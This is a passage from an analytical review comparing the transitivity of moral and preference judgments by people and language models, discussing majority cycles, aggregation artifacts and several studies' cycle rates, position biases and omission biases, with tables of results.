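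| Person | Worst | Middle | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | x | y | z |
| Ben | y | z | x |
| Cara | z | x | y |

Ann and Cara judge x worse than y, Ann and Ben judge y worse than z, and Ben and Cara judge z worse than x. The majority judgments therefore form a cycle, with a two-to-one vote on every pair, although each person always follows a single ranking. The adviser who always picks the nearest meeting place has the same three rankings, each on a different day of the week.

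A majority can also hide individual people's cycles. Suppose three other people compare harms a, b, c and d, and each follows the ranking abcd except on one pair. One judges c worse than a, another judges d worse than b, and the third judges d worse than a. The first two people each have one cyclic triad out of four and the third has two, so their average cycle rate is 33%, which is higher than guessing would produce. But the majority has no cycles, because the other two people outvote each departure from the ranking.

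Another way to use a crowd, without voting, is to pick a person at random for each question. The table gives the cycle rate for both groups under each method.

| Who answers | Ann, Ben and Cara | Three people with one reversed pair each |
|---|---|---|
| Each person answers every question (average rate) | 0% | 33% |
| A randomly chosen person answers each question | 33% | 28% |
| The majority decides each question | 100% | 0% |

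Taking the majority view removes much of the noise in individual answers. If eleven people share a ranking and each independently errs on 20% of answers, each person's cycle rate is 16%, but the majority's is only about 1.2%. We should therefore expect a crowd's majority to have a low cycle rate if people broadly agree, even if they are individually careless.

### What averages show about individuals

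Researchers often average people's choice probabilities instead of counting votes, then test the result. If each person's probabilities fit the general random utility model, the average will too, but the average can also fit when individuals' probabilities don't. The same is true of averaging one person's answers to different vignettes. For example, two people with opposite cyclic preferences average 50% on every pair, which fits the model. Similarly, for four of the five language models that Wasson and colleagues tested, the averaged answers fitted the random utility model, but the answers to most of the separate sets of questions did not.

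If a crowd's true average probabilities violate the model, at least one member's must too, but we learn nothing about any member from averages that satisfy it. We also can't infer from a majority cycle that any member's preferences are cyclic. In the life-saving experiment, 58% of people preferred group 1 to group 2, 54% preferred group 2 to group 3, and between 24% and 42% preferred group 1 to group 3. The sum of the first two shares minus the third is between 0.70 and 0.88, within the triangle inequality's limit of 1, so a crowd of people with transitive rankings could have produced the majority's cycle on these three groups. The experimenters had to score each person separately to find that about 40% of participants had cycles.

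Researchers have often overlooked that majority choices may not reflect any individual's preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues criticise a 2006 paper that judged theories of choice by how many majority choices each predicted. The priority heuristic, a rule that can produce cycles, predicted the most, but the majority could match such a rule on every pair even if nobody in the sample used it. *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences* adds that larger samples and replications cannot detect or repair this kind of error, because it concerns the whole population rather than chance variation in the sample.

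Pooling different kinds of question can cause a similar problem even with a single respondent. Davis-Stober and colleagues argued that apparent violations of weak stochastic transitivity in a perceptual task could be an artifact of combining different types of trial. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Davis-Stober et al*, called that analysis misleading and defended their original finding that people's estimate of an option depends on what it competes with. The dispute does not show that pooling people explains reported irrationality in general, and violations have also appeared under stricter conditions. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) describes violations as rare but reports some in an experiment that showed each choice on a single display and used an analysis method Regenwetter and colleagues had recommended.

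### How often real majorities cycle

Majority cycles are possible whenever people disagree, but they seem uncommon in real votes. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) notes that researchers have found cycles in some large elections but have not done enough work to establish how common they are.

The probability of a majority cycle arising by chance is a rough baseline. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) puts it at 1/16, or 6.25%, for three options and a very large number of voters, if every way of dividing the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. If each voter instead picks one of the six rankings at random, the probability is about 8.8%. Both figures are well below 25% because each voter's answers follow a ranking. If a large crowd guessed separately on each pair, the majority would be cyclic 25% of the time, the same as a single guesser.

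*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports that in 86% of its elections, one option beat every other in head-to-head votes. In another 8%, an option tied at least once but never lost. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to at least one other, which can happen only if the majority's preferences form a cycle. That share was 35% among city rankings, one of the kinds of data analysed. The "elections" also include Formula 1 and Tour de France results, so the overall figure depends partly on what the researchers chose to collect.

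*Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023) checks each election in a database of 1,079 for a group of candidates, equal in number to the seats, who each beat every candidate outside the group. Only 18 elections (1.7%) had no such group. Each of those 18 must contain a cycle or a tie, but the test misses any cycle entirely inside or entirely outside the group.

These figures are shares of elections rather than triads, so they are not directly comparable to a cycle rate. They also come from data in which every voter ranks the options, so no single voter's preferences can be cyclic. In a survey of pairwise questions, a majority cycle can come from disagreement between people, cycles in individual people's answers, or both.

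### Whether a model is more like a person or a crowd

The case for comparing a model with one person is based on how people use models. A user asks a single system a question and reads a single answer. If she asks three related questions and the answers form a cycle, it doesn't help her that they reflect the views of three different groups of people. She could reasonably expect consistent advice from one adviser.

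The argument for comparing a model with the majority is that the model's answers draw on many people. Chawla and colleagues point out that models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from feedback by many annotators who may judge the same comparison by different standards. They call the result a "parliament of thoughts". On this view, a model's repeated answers resemble votes by different people, and it would be unfair to expect them to be as consistent as one person's. Population-level choices are also worth studying in their own right. McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024), in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, describe an experiment designed to test whether such choices satisfy transitivity conditions in 32 domains, from fine art to pizza toppings.

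There is also a moral argument for using the crowd as the comparison. Wasson and colleagues cite a proposal that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments rather than a single consistent one. They suggest that the general random utility model is a natural test of whether a model does this. They add that one ranking applied firmly may be the better target in high-stakes settings governed by a protocol.

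The argument from training explains why a model might give cyclic answers, but it doesn't show that users should accept them. Moral pluralism doesn't require cycles either. A model could draw on many rankings but keep to one throughout a conversation, so no user would see a cycle. If it drew a new ranking for every question, up to a third of a user's triads could be cyclic even though each ranking was transitive.

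For a practical decision, it makes more sense to compare the model with whoever would otherwise answer the questions. If one doctor would decide all the cases, the right comparison is one person who answers every question. If patients would see whichever doctor was on duty, the right comparison is a randomly chosen person for each question. A hospital staffed by Ann, Ben and Cara would then have a cycle rate of 33%. If an ethics committee would vote, the right comparison is the majority. Researchers should therefore keep each person's answers separate so that they can calculate all three rates, because they cannot recover the individual rates from pooled data.

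Models and people also have to be scored the same way. Taking a model's more probable answer on each pair is like taking a majority vote over many sampled answers, which removes noise. The closest human equivalent is a person's most frequent answer over many repetitions of the same question. A person who answers each question once will look less consistent by comparison.

### Seven models and a crowd on the same moral dilemmas

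Chawla and colleagues tested the idea of a model as a crowd. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 7 billion to 35 billion parameters. The moral questions came from the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked people what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. Each question described two characters from a set of 50 and asked which should be sacrificed. The characters differed in features such as age, sex, profession and whether they were crossing legally.

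Fifty characters form 1,225 pairs. The experimenters presented each pair in four wordings and both orders, and collected several answers under each of the eight conditions. They labelled the characters with random letters and discarded any reply that did not name one of the two characters.

For each triad, the researchers measured how far the answers fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picked x over y 90% of the time, y over z 80% and x over z 60%, the shortfall would be 90 − 60, or 30 percentage points. They averaged the shortfall over all triads. To estimate how large this average would be if the answers came from one ranking with independent noise, they fitted a curve in which the probability of picking one character over another depended only on the gap between their overall scores, and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it.

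The real shortfall was larger than the simulated one for all seven models. This was also true within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, so mixing those conditions doesn't explain the result. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

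The control for labels is less convincing. The published algorithm draws two letters for each pair and keeps them for all eight conditions. If a model is biased towards certain letters, it will lean towards the same option in that pair every time. This could produce apparent intransitivity that the checks on wording and order would not detect. Drawing new letters for every question would rule this out.

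Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five rankings. It assumes that each answer comes from one ranking, which the respondent uses with probability π. Under that ranking, she flips a coin with probability α and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so she picks x over y with probability

α/2 + (1 − α) × wₓ / (wₓ + wᵧ)

They summarised the result as an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), which is 1 if one ranking accounts for every answer and 2 if two rankings each account for half. They also fitted the model to the human answers. In the table, the excess shortfall is the shortfall beyond what one ranking with independent noise would produce, using the median of the eight conditions.

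| Respondent | Excess shortfall (percentage points) | Effective number of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.89 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 3.86 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.81 |
| People (pooled) | | 2.57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.00 |

By this measure, four of the models gave more varied answers than a crowd of people. The highest figures are uncertain. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is close to the maximum of five, so the true number could be higher, and in simulations the method recovered five rankings less accurately than four. The fit for Qwen 2.5 also failed the researchers' checks.

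Models with more rankings did not tend to have a larger excess shortfall. GPT-OSS 20B had nearly four rankings and the smallest excess, while Gemma 4 31B had one ranking and a slightly larger excess. A single ranking with coin flips cannot produce that excess, so something other than a mixture of rankings must explain the intransitivity, at least for Gemma 4 31B. The mixture model still usually predicted answers to unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with some of its largest gains on the Moral Machine questions.

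A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. Chawla and colleagues also asked the models which of two US cities had the larger population, a question with one correct ranking, and four of the seven still needed more than two effective rankings. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third of the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The researchers call this structured confusion and interpret the moral rankings as competing values, but similar confusion about particular characters could produce the same pattern.

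The human answers split into three components:

| Share of comparisons | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 59% | Tends to protect children and pregnant women and to sacrifice executives and criminals |
| 26% | Protects law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives, at the expense of children and pregnant women |
| 15% | Unrelated to the ranking that Gemma 4 31B follows |

Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the largest human component (correlation 0.68). If the three components were strict rankings that people applied without error, the largest would win every vote and the majority would have no cycles. But up to 28% of passes through a triad could still be cyclic if a different person answered each question.

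The percentages are shares of comparisons, not of people. The 59% figure could mean that 59% of people always protect the vulnerable, or that everyone does so 59% of the time. The pooled data would look the same in either case, and could also look the same if many people had cyclic preferences that cancelled out. The human figure of 2.57 is therefore no evidence of how often one person gives cyclic answers, or of whether a typical person is closer to Gemma 4 31B or to DeepSeek-R1.

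The choice of characters may also have affected the comparison. People voted on 60 characters. Chawla and colleagues removed six that ranked entirely above or entirely below the rest in those votes, then chose 50 of the remaining 54 at random. Removing the clear-cut cases probably made the questions harder for both people and models.

Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish several rankings from one ranking with correlated noise. Suppose a respondent has one ranking but sometimes gives extra weight to youth. Her scores for all the children then rise or fall together, and her answers may look as if they came from two rankings. The test that rejected a single ranking assumed independent noise, so it does not rule out this explanation. The researchers add that nothing outside the choice data has yet confirmed the separate rankings, and suggest looking for evidence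 of them in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

Finding out how many rankings one person uses would require asking that person about each pair many times. Asking 20 times per pair would take 24,500 questions with all 50 characters. With seven characters it would take only 420, which someone could answer over several sessions.

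## Transitivity tests of language models on moral pairs

Wasson and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether language models rank moral wrongs. Between January and April 2026, they adapted the design of the 28-person study to test five widely used models. They sorted vignettes for the seven moral principles into six blocks by seriousness, from violations such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats to ones such as a mayor saying that the neighbouring town is much better. Each model compared all 21 pairs within a block, once in each order of presentation, which gave 12 choice sets per model and 60 in all. They switched reasoning off and read each choice probability from the first token.

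The table shows how many of each language model's 12 sets fitted the three transitive models, and how many of its 420 triads were cyclic when its more probable answer counted as its choice.

| Language model | Weak utility model | 90% version | General random utility model | Cyclic triads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 (0.5%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 (1.0%) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 (2.1%) |
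| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 (2.4%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 (3.3%) |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 39 of 2,100 (1.9%) |

In 36 sets (60%), a single ranking agreed with the more probable answer on every pair. Random answers would do this in 0.24% of sets, so even Llama 4 did far better than guessing. But the models seldom favored the higher-ranked option strongly on every pair. DeepSeek fitted the weak utility model in nine sets and the 90% version in none, so each of its sets contained at least one pair on which it gave neither answer a probability of at least 90%. A user who got one randomly drawn answer to each question would therefore probably see more cycles from DeepSeek than the 1.0% in the table.

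Only 13 sets fitted the general random utility model, which Wasson and colleagues take as a sign that the language models rarely drew on several transitive rankings. That is correct for exact probabilities, but a set can fail by a tiny margin. Suppose a model judges x worse than y with probability 0.99, y worse than z with probability 0.99, and x worse than z with probability 0.95. A mixture of rankings would require at least 0.98 for the last pair, so the set fails although the model almost always follows the ranking xyz. Llama 4, for example, failed the general random utility model in all 12 of its sets, but in one of them it followed a single ranking with at least 90% probability on all 21 pairs.

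### Where the cycles occurred

The cycles were spread unevenly over the principles. Each principle belongs to 15 of the 35 triads in a set, so an even spread would put each one in about 17 of the 39 cyclic triads. Physical care appears in only two. Most rankings placed it at or near the top, and an option that beats nearly everything else is unlikely to be in a cycle. Emotional care, which usually came in the middle, appears in 25.

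One triad in the second block accounts for five of the 39 cycles. In its three vignettes, a staff member talks over the mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks just like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general says publicly that he would never buy an American product. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek gave cyclic answers to this triad in both orders of presentation, and Llama 4 did so in one. These were GPT-5.2's only cycles in the experiment. Unrelated errors would be unlikely to produce so many cycles on the same three vignettes, so something about the vignettes probably caused them, but the probabilities alone are not enough to identify it.

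### Swapping the two options

Changing which vignette came first should not affect a moral judgment. But in eight of the 30 combinations of language model and block, the swap changed whether the answers fitted the weak utility model, and in five it changed whether they fitted the general random utility model. In 26, it changed the ranking or the list of cyclic triads.

The last figure counts a swap of two neighbours in the ranking the same as a complete reversal. Comparing the published rankings pair by pair shows both kinds of change, in different models. The table covers the blocks in which a model produced a ranking in both orders.

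| Language model | Blocks with a ranking in both orders | Pairs ranked the opposite way after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 4 of 105 (4%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 37 of 42 (88%) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 38 of 42 (90%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 20 of 21 (95%) |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek gave almost the same rankings in both orders, while the other three models nearly reversed theirs. In its fourth block, for example, Grok ranked running over a squirrel as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other.

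A model reverses its judgment after the swap when it gives the same number both times. A model that always answered "1" would reverse every judgment, but its answers would form a ranking only if the order of the vignettes within the pairs happened to follow one. Rankings that are near mirror images of each other would therefore be a strange result of a simple position bias. They could also come from an error in matching the answers to the swapped questions with the right vignettes. Wasson and colleagues treat the reversals as a real effect of presentation order, and they have published the probabilities, so others can check this.

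A slip of that kind would not change the number of sets that fitted each transitive model. If every judgment in a set is reversed, a ranking is still a ranking, a cycle is still a cycle, and a mixture of rankings is still a mixture of rankings. But the slip would undermine the evidence on order effects for those three language models and every result that depends on combining the two orders.

### What pooling did to the answers

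When Wasson and colleagues averaged each language model's 12 sets, four of the five language models fitted both the weak utility model and the general random utility model, but none fitted the 90% version. All four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, as did most of the 28 people. Gemini's averaged data fitted the general random utility model, but none of its separate sets did.

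Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact and conclude that the shared hierarchy does not describe the models' actual choices. Their argument is convincing for Gemini and Grok. If a model gives nearly opposite answers in the two orders, its averages will be close to 50%, and probabilities between one third and two thirds can never violate a triangle inequality. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.2. The paper states that the model's pooled ranking matches none of its separate rankings, but in the published tables the fourth block matches the pooled ranking in both orders.

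Pooling had the opposite effect on Llama 4. Only 3.3% of its triads were cyclic in the separate sets, but 11 of 35 (31%) were cyclic after pooling, slightly more than random answers would produce. When large leanings in opposite directions cancel out, small remaining differences decide each pair, and these need not be consistent with one another. A pooled cycle rate can therefore be too low or, as here, roughly ten times too high.

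### Limits of the experiment

All the questions used one wording, and another could have produced different rankings or cycles. Wasson and colleagues cite Oh and Demberg (2025), who found that small changes to a prompt's structure altered models' judgments of moral dilemmas. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* also cites van Nuenen and Sachdeva's *The fragility of moral judgment in large language models* (2026) as part of a large literature on inconsistent model judgments.

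The violations within a block were not equally serious, which makes the test easier. Wasson and colleagues point out that this does not invalidate a test of whether any ranking exists. But a high rank for physical care may reflect how bad those particular acts were rather than how much weight the model gives the principle. The experimenters did not check whether the models would assign the vignettes to the same principles as the human raters.

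The experiment excluded Anthropic's Claude models and any answers given after reasoning. Wasson and colleagues regard the effect of reasoning on transitivity as an open question. Other studies have examined the effects of reasoning and scale, but with different questions and measures of consistency.

### Larger and more capable models

*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for testing whether models make contradictory comparisons, based on transitivity, commutativity (the same judgment when the options swap places) and consistency under negation. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) examined ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and found violations of transitivity only in the versions with extra training for conversation and following instructions. All these models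 are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The best-known evidence on how transitivity changes with model scale is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer, using 500 outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The estimated probability that a randomly sampled triad of outcomes would be cyclic fell sharply as models scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and was below 1% for the largest models.

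That figure does not show that large models almost never give cyclic answers to hard moral questions. The outcomes range from small personal gains to changes affecting whole societies, which means many triads contain at least one easy comparison. The models were also asked what they would prefer, not what is morally worse. And Mazeika and colleagues combined the answers from both orders of presentation, which can hide or create cycles.

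*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) also found that more capable models made fewer cyclic choices, though it tested choices between tasks rather than moral wrongs. Each of the 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to choose which of two questions to answer and then answer it, so its choices had consequences. The correlation between cycle probability and score on a general index of AI ability was −0.67.

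Position bias explains part of this trend. The experimenters placed the two questions in random order, so a model that always picked the first would have a cycle rate of 25%. Without the six models that leaned most strongly towards one position, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation (−0.43) was no longer statistically significant. In a second set of choices between professional tasks, the correlation without such models was only −0.25. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because a cyclic preference is incoherent whatever its source. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict a model's behaviour, but a lower cycle rate may reflect less position bias rather than more consistent values.

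A third study, *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), found no steady improvement with scale. The researchers took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, and prefers an improved version of A to A itself, it should also prefer the improved version to B, because choosing B would complete a cycle. They had each model compare all seven versions with each of 30 fixed alternatives, which gave 3,000 seven-step curves per model. A curve passed if the model chose each version at least as often as every worse one.

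Without reasoning, 25.3% of curves passed for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1% for the larger GPT-5.4 Mini, and only 41.3% for the full GPT-5.4. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, reached 60.0%. The models picked the better version in about 97% of direct comparisons, but their choices became inconsistent when they compared those versions with something else. Ajayi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that small models may gain coherence from distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs.

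A curve fails if it dips even slightly anywhere in the seven steps, so choices can mostly move in the right direction even when the pass rate is 60%. The 40% failure rate cannot be treated as a cycle rate.

None of the models in these studies came out in the second half of 2026. If cycles become rarer as models improve, the published rates may be higher than those of the newest models.

### Answers with reasoning switched on

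Ajayi and colleagues also tested six models both with and without reasoning. The table shows the share of curves that passed and the share with a statistically significant upward trend, meaning the model clearly chose better versions more often.

| Language model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
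| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate for five of the six models and lowered it for GLM-4.5. GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning did better than the full GPT-5.4 without it.

Some of the improvement may come from flat curves, which always pass. A model produces a flat curve when it rejects all seven versions of an outcome in favour of the alternative. People who refuse every trade between lives look perfectly consistent for the same reason. Reasoning reduced the share of curves with a clear upward trend in all six models, which would happen if more curves became flat. For Opus 4.6 and Nemotron, this share fell by more than the pass rate rose, so flat curves might explain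 the whole gain. For the three GPT-5.4 models, the pass rate rose by more than the share fell, which makes a real improvement more likely.

The gains also varied by subject. Averaged over the models with reasoning on, 89% of curves for outcomes about life and species passed, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreements about values in their training text. However, the comparison uses only four outcomes on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion.

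Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested transitivity more directly, and some of their triads were moral. In one, a model compared telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that results in a death, and staying silent, which also results in a death, and it could answer "Indifferent". The transitivity score was the share of triads with transitive answers. The experimenters combined it with scores for three other axioms of rational choice. Models scored higher when they reasoned before answering. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a paper on testing and improving models' consistency, describes the improvement as substantial.

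This is evidence that reasoning helps, but not that it helps with difficult moral choices specifically. The models were small (about 4 to 8 billion parameters), and many of the questions were about sums of money, where a model that works out the expected values will be consistent. The moral example is also fairly easy, because only one of the three options saves a life.

Allowing indifference also lets a model pass by answering "Indifferent" to everything, which never violates transitivity. Reasoning can lead to this answer even when one option looks clearly better. When asked to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today, Qwen3-8B worked out that waiting was better at realistic interest rates, but still answered "Indifferent".

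Models that reason can still be intransitive on moral questions. In the Moral Machine experiment by Chawla and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3, which reasoned before choosing, were among the models that departed from a single noisy ranking. Of all seven models, GPT-OSS departed least and OLMo 3 most. But these models differ in much more than reasoning, so the results do not show whether reasoning helped any of them. Testing that would require the same model to answer the same moral pairs with reasoning on and off.

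### Why the published rates do not form one ranking

The studies measure different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Options compared | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wasson and colleagues | Seven moral violations per block | Share of choice sets that fit each transitive model |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 states of the world | Probability that a sampled triad is cyclic, with both orders combined |
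| Wang and colleagues | Questions and work tasks | Probability that a sampled triad is cyclic, from the observed choices |
| Tak and colleagues | Economic and moral options | Share of triads with transitive answers, with indifference allowed |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Seven versions of an outcome against fixed alternatives | Share of seven-step curves with no dip |
| Chawla and colleagues | 50 possible victims of a self-driving car | Average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity, in percentage points |

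The same answers can score well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a model judges x worse than y with probability 0.95, y worse than z with probability 0.95, and x worse than z with probability 0.7. Its more probable answers form the ranking xyz, so its cycle rate is zero and it fits the weak utility model. If the experimenter instead draws one answer per pair, 27% of passes will be cyclic, more than guessing would produce. The triad also fails the general random utility model and falls short of strong stochastic transitivity by 25 percentage points.

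Comparing people with models would require the same options as well as the same measure, because the options affect the results so much. Chawla and colleagues tested seven models on jokes, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes as well as moral dilemmas. Six of the seven had their largest excess shortfall on the moral dilemmas. For Qwen 3.6, the excess was 8.6 percentage points when it chose whom to sacrifice and 0.02 percentage points when it chose the larger of two cities.

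## The same dilemmas given to people and to models

Several research groups have asked people and language models matching moral questions. Most measured agreement, which is how closely a model's choices match people's. A model can agree with people and still give cyclic answers, or often disagree with them and give none. For example, a model that copied the majority's choices on the five patient groups that Voorhoeve and colleagues used would give cyclic answers on two of the ten triads.

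### The same seven moral principles

The closest match is between the 28 people in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* and the five language models that Wasson and colleagues tested. Both studies compared violations of the same seven principles in pairs. Every person passed the test of the weak utility model, but only 36 of the models' 60 sets of answers (60%) did. People look far more consistent on these figures, but the studies obtained and tested the choice probabilities differently, and may also have differed in which answers they combined.

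The 28 people answered each pair repeatedly, whereas Wasson and colleagues read the models' first-token probabilities, which took only one prompt for each pair in each order. A person's repeated answers also reflect slips, changes of mind and memories of earlier answers, none of which affect a first-token probability. Unlike the models, the people could think before answering.

The test was also stricter for models, which failed on any violation beyond rounding error, while people failed only if a violation was statistically significant. When 18 students chose between gambles, 52 of their 54 sets of answers (96%) passed the significance test, but only 36 (67%) satisfied every triangle inequality exactly. Some of the 16 sets that passed only the significance test probably missed the exact standard just because 20 answers per pair give a rough estimate, a problem that first-token probabilities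 do not have. Others may have had small but real violations, which would have counted against a model.

Wasson and colleagues scored each model block by block, but the 28-person study may have combined each person's answers to different vignettes. If it did, the comparable model figures are those for the average of each model's 12 sets.

| Respondents | Weak utility model | Version with little noise | General random utility model |
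|---|---|---|---|
| 28 people | 28 of 28 | Poor fit | 28 of 28 |
| Five language models, sets averaged | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Five language models, sets scored separately | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

All 28 people passed, as did 4 of the 5 language models, which is weak evidence that people are more consistent. A single failure assigned at random among the 33 respondents would fall on a model 15% of the time. Llama 4, the model that failed, might also have passed a significance test. The averaged figures do not establish that people and models are equally consistent either, because averaging may have hidden failures in some of the 28 people, as it did in Gemini.

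An analyst could make the comparison fairer without asking the models any new questions, because Wasson and colleagues have published the probabilities. The analyst would draw as many answers per pair as the people gave, combine them across vignettes and run the same significance test. Scoring people block by block would be harder. The six blocks contain 126 pairs, so asking about each pair 20 times would take 2,520 answers per person, or about 15 hours at the pace of the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues. A single block would take about two and a half hours, which is feasible over several sessions.

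### Gambles designed for people

In a 2025 study, Song and colleagues gave ten versions of the language model Llama gambles that psychologists had designed for people. These are not moral questions, but the experiment closely follows the method used with people. It used five sets of five gambles, including three of Tversky's. Each pair appeared in both orders with ten random seeds (numbers that fix the random part of a model's output). This gave 20 answers per pair, as many as each of Tversky's eight participants and the 18 students gave. The questions displayed prizes and probabilities in six formats. Each of the 60,000 choices had its own prompt, so no choice could influence another.

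Song and colleagues calculated two Bayes factors for each of the 300 combinations of the ten Llama versions, five gamble sets and six formats. They found substantial evidence against weak stochastic transitivity in one combination (0.3%) and against the general random utility model in ten (3.3%). All 11 failures came from chat or instruct versions, which have extra training for conversation and following instructions, and none came from base versions. Llama 3 8B Instruct accounted for seven of the failures.

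People did much worse on a similar test. When Brown and colleagues reanalyzed lottery choices using the same threshold, they found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for ten of 30 people (33%) and against the general random utility model for nine (30%).

The lotteries were different, however, and a model can pass this test without having any preferences. Song and colleagues pooled the answers from both orders, so a model that always picked the first gamble would choose each gamble exactly half the time against every other. Its Bayes factor for the general random utility model would be about 19, close to the maximum of around 20, because a mixture of rankings easily produces probabilities near one half. Its Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity would be 1, which is no evidence either way.

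The results for the base versions consistently favoured the general random utility model. Position bias or guessing would produce that result, although firm transitive preferences could too. Position bias or guessing in the base versions could also explain why only chat and instruct versions failed, because probabilities close to one half cannot violate a triangle inequality. Song and colleagues suggest instead that the extra training made answers more variable and more dependent on the user's input, and the published counts of failures are consistent with either explanation.

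The question's format also seemed to matter. Eight of the 11 failures occurred when the question gave probabilities as percentages, and six of these also had a dollar sign before the prize. One gamble set may have been too easy. As published, three of its ten pairs include a gamble that is no better than the other in any respect and worse in at least one, apparently because of an error in copying Tversky's probabilities. If the models saw the published numbers, those pairs required no trade-off.

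### Biases towards "no" and towards inaction

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2024) compared people and models on the same dilemmas, but measured biases rather than cycles. In its first study, a representative sample of 285 Americans and several language models answered 22 questions. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen of the questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought.

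The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest was at stake. In the moral dilemmas, they had a stronger omission bias, which is a tendency to favour doing nothing over acting. This bias need not cause cycles, because a respondent who adds the same penalty to every option that involves acting still gives each option a single score, so her choices fit a ranking.

A second bias, toward answering "no", could also cause cyclic answers. Most of the models had this bias, so their advice could reverse when a question asked about not doing something instead of doing it. Cheung and colleagues confirmed this with 474 people and reworded dilemmas, then with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". On the Reddit dilemmas, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models, according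 to 404 Media.

Suppose an experimenter turns a triad into three yes-or-no questions: "Is x worse than y?", "Is y worse than z?" and "Is z worse than x?" If "no" counts as choosing the other option, a model that always answers "no" gives a cycle. If the last question is "Is x worse than z?" instead, three "no" answers fit the ranking zyx. Two of the eight ways to word the three questions produce a cycle, so if the wording is chosen at random, a model that always says "no" has a cycle rate of 25%, the same as random answering. Asking which option is worse avoids this bias, but the model may favour whichever option comes first.

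Cheung and colleagues also looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained for chat had strong omission and yes–no biases. The version without further training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Like the results for gambles, this suggests that chat training can make answers less consistent. The evidence is stronger here than for gambles, because guessing by the version without further training would not explain why Centaur also lacked the biases.

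### Self-driving car dilemmas

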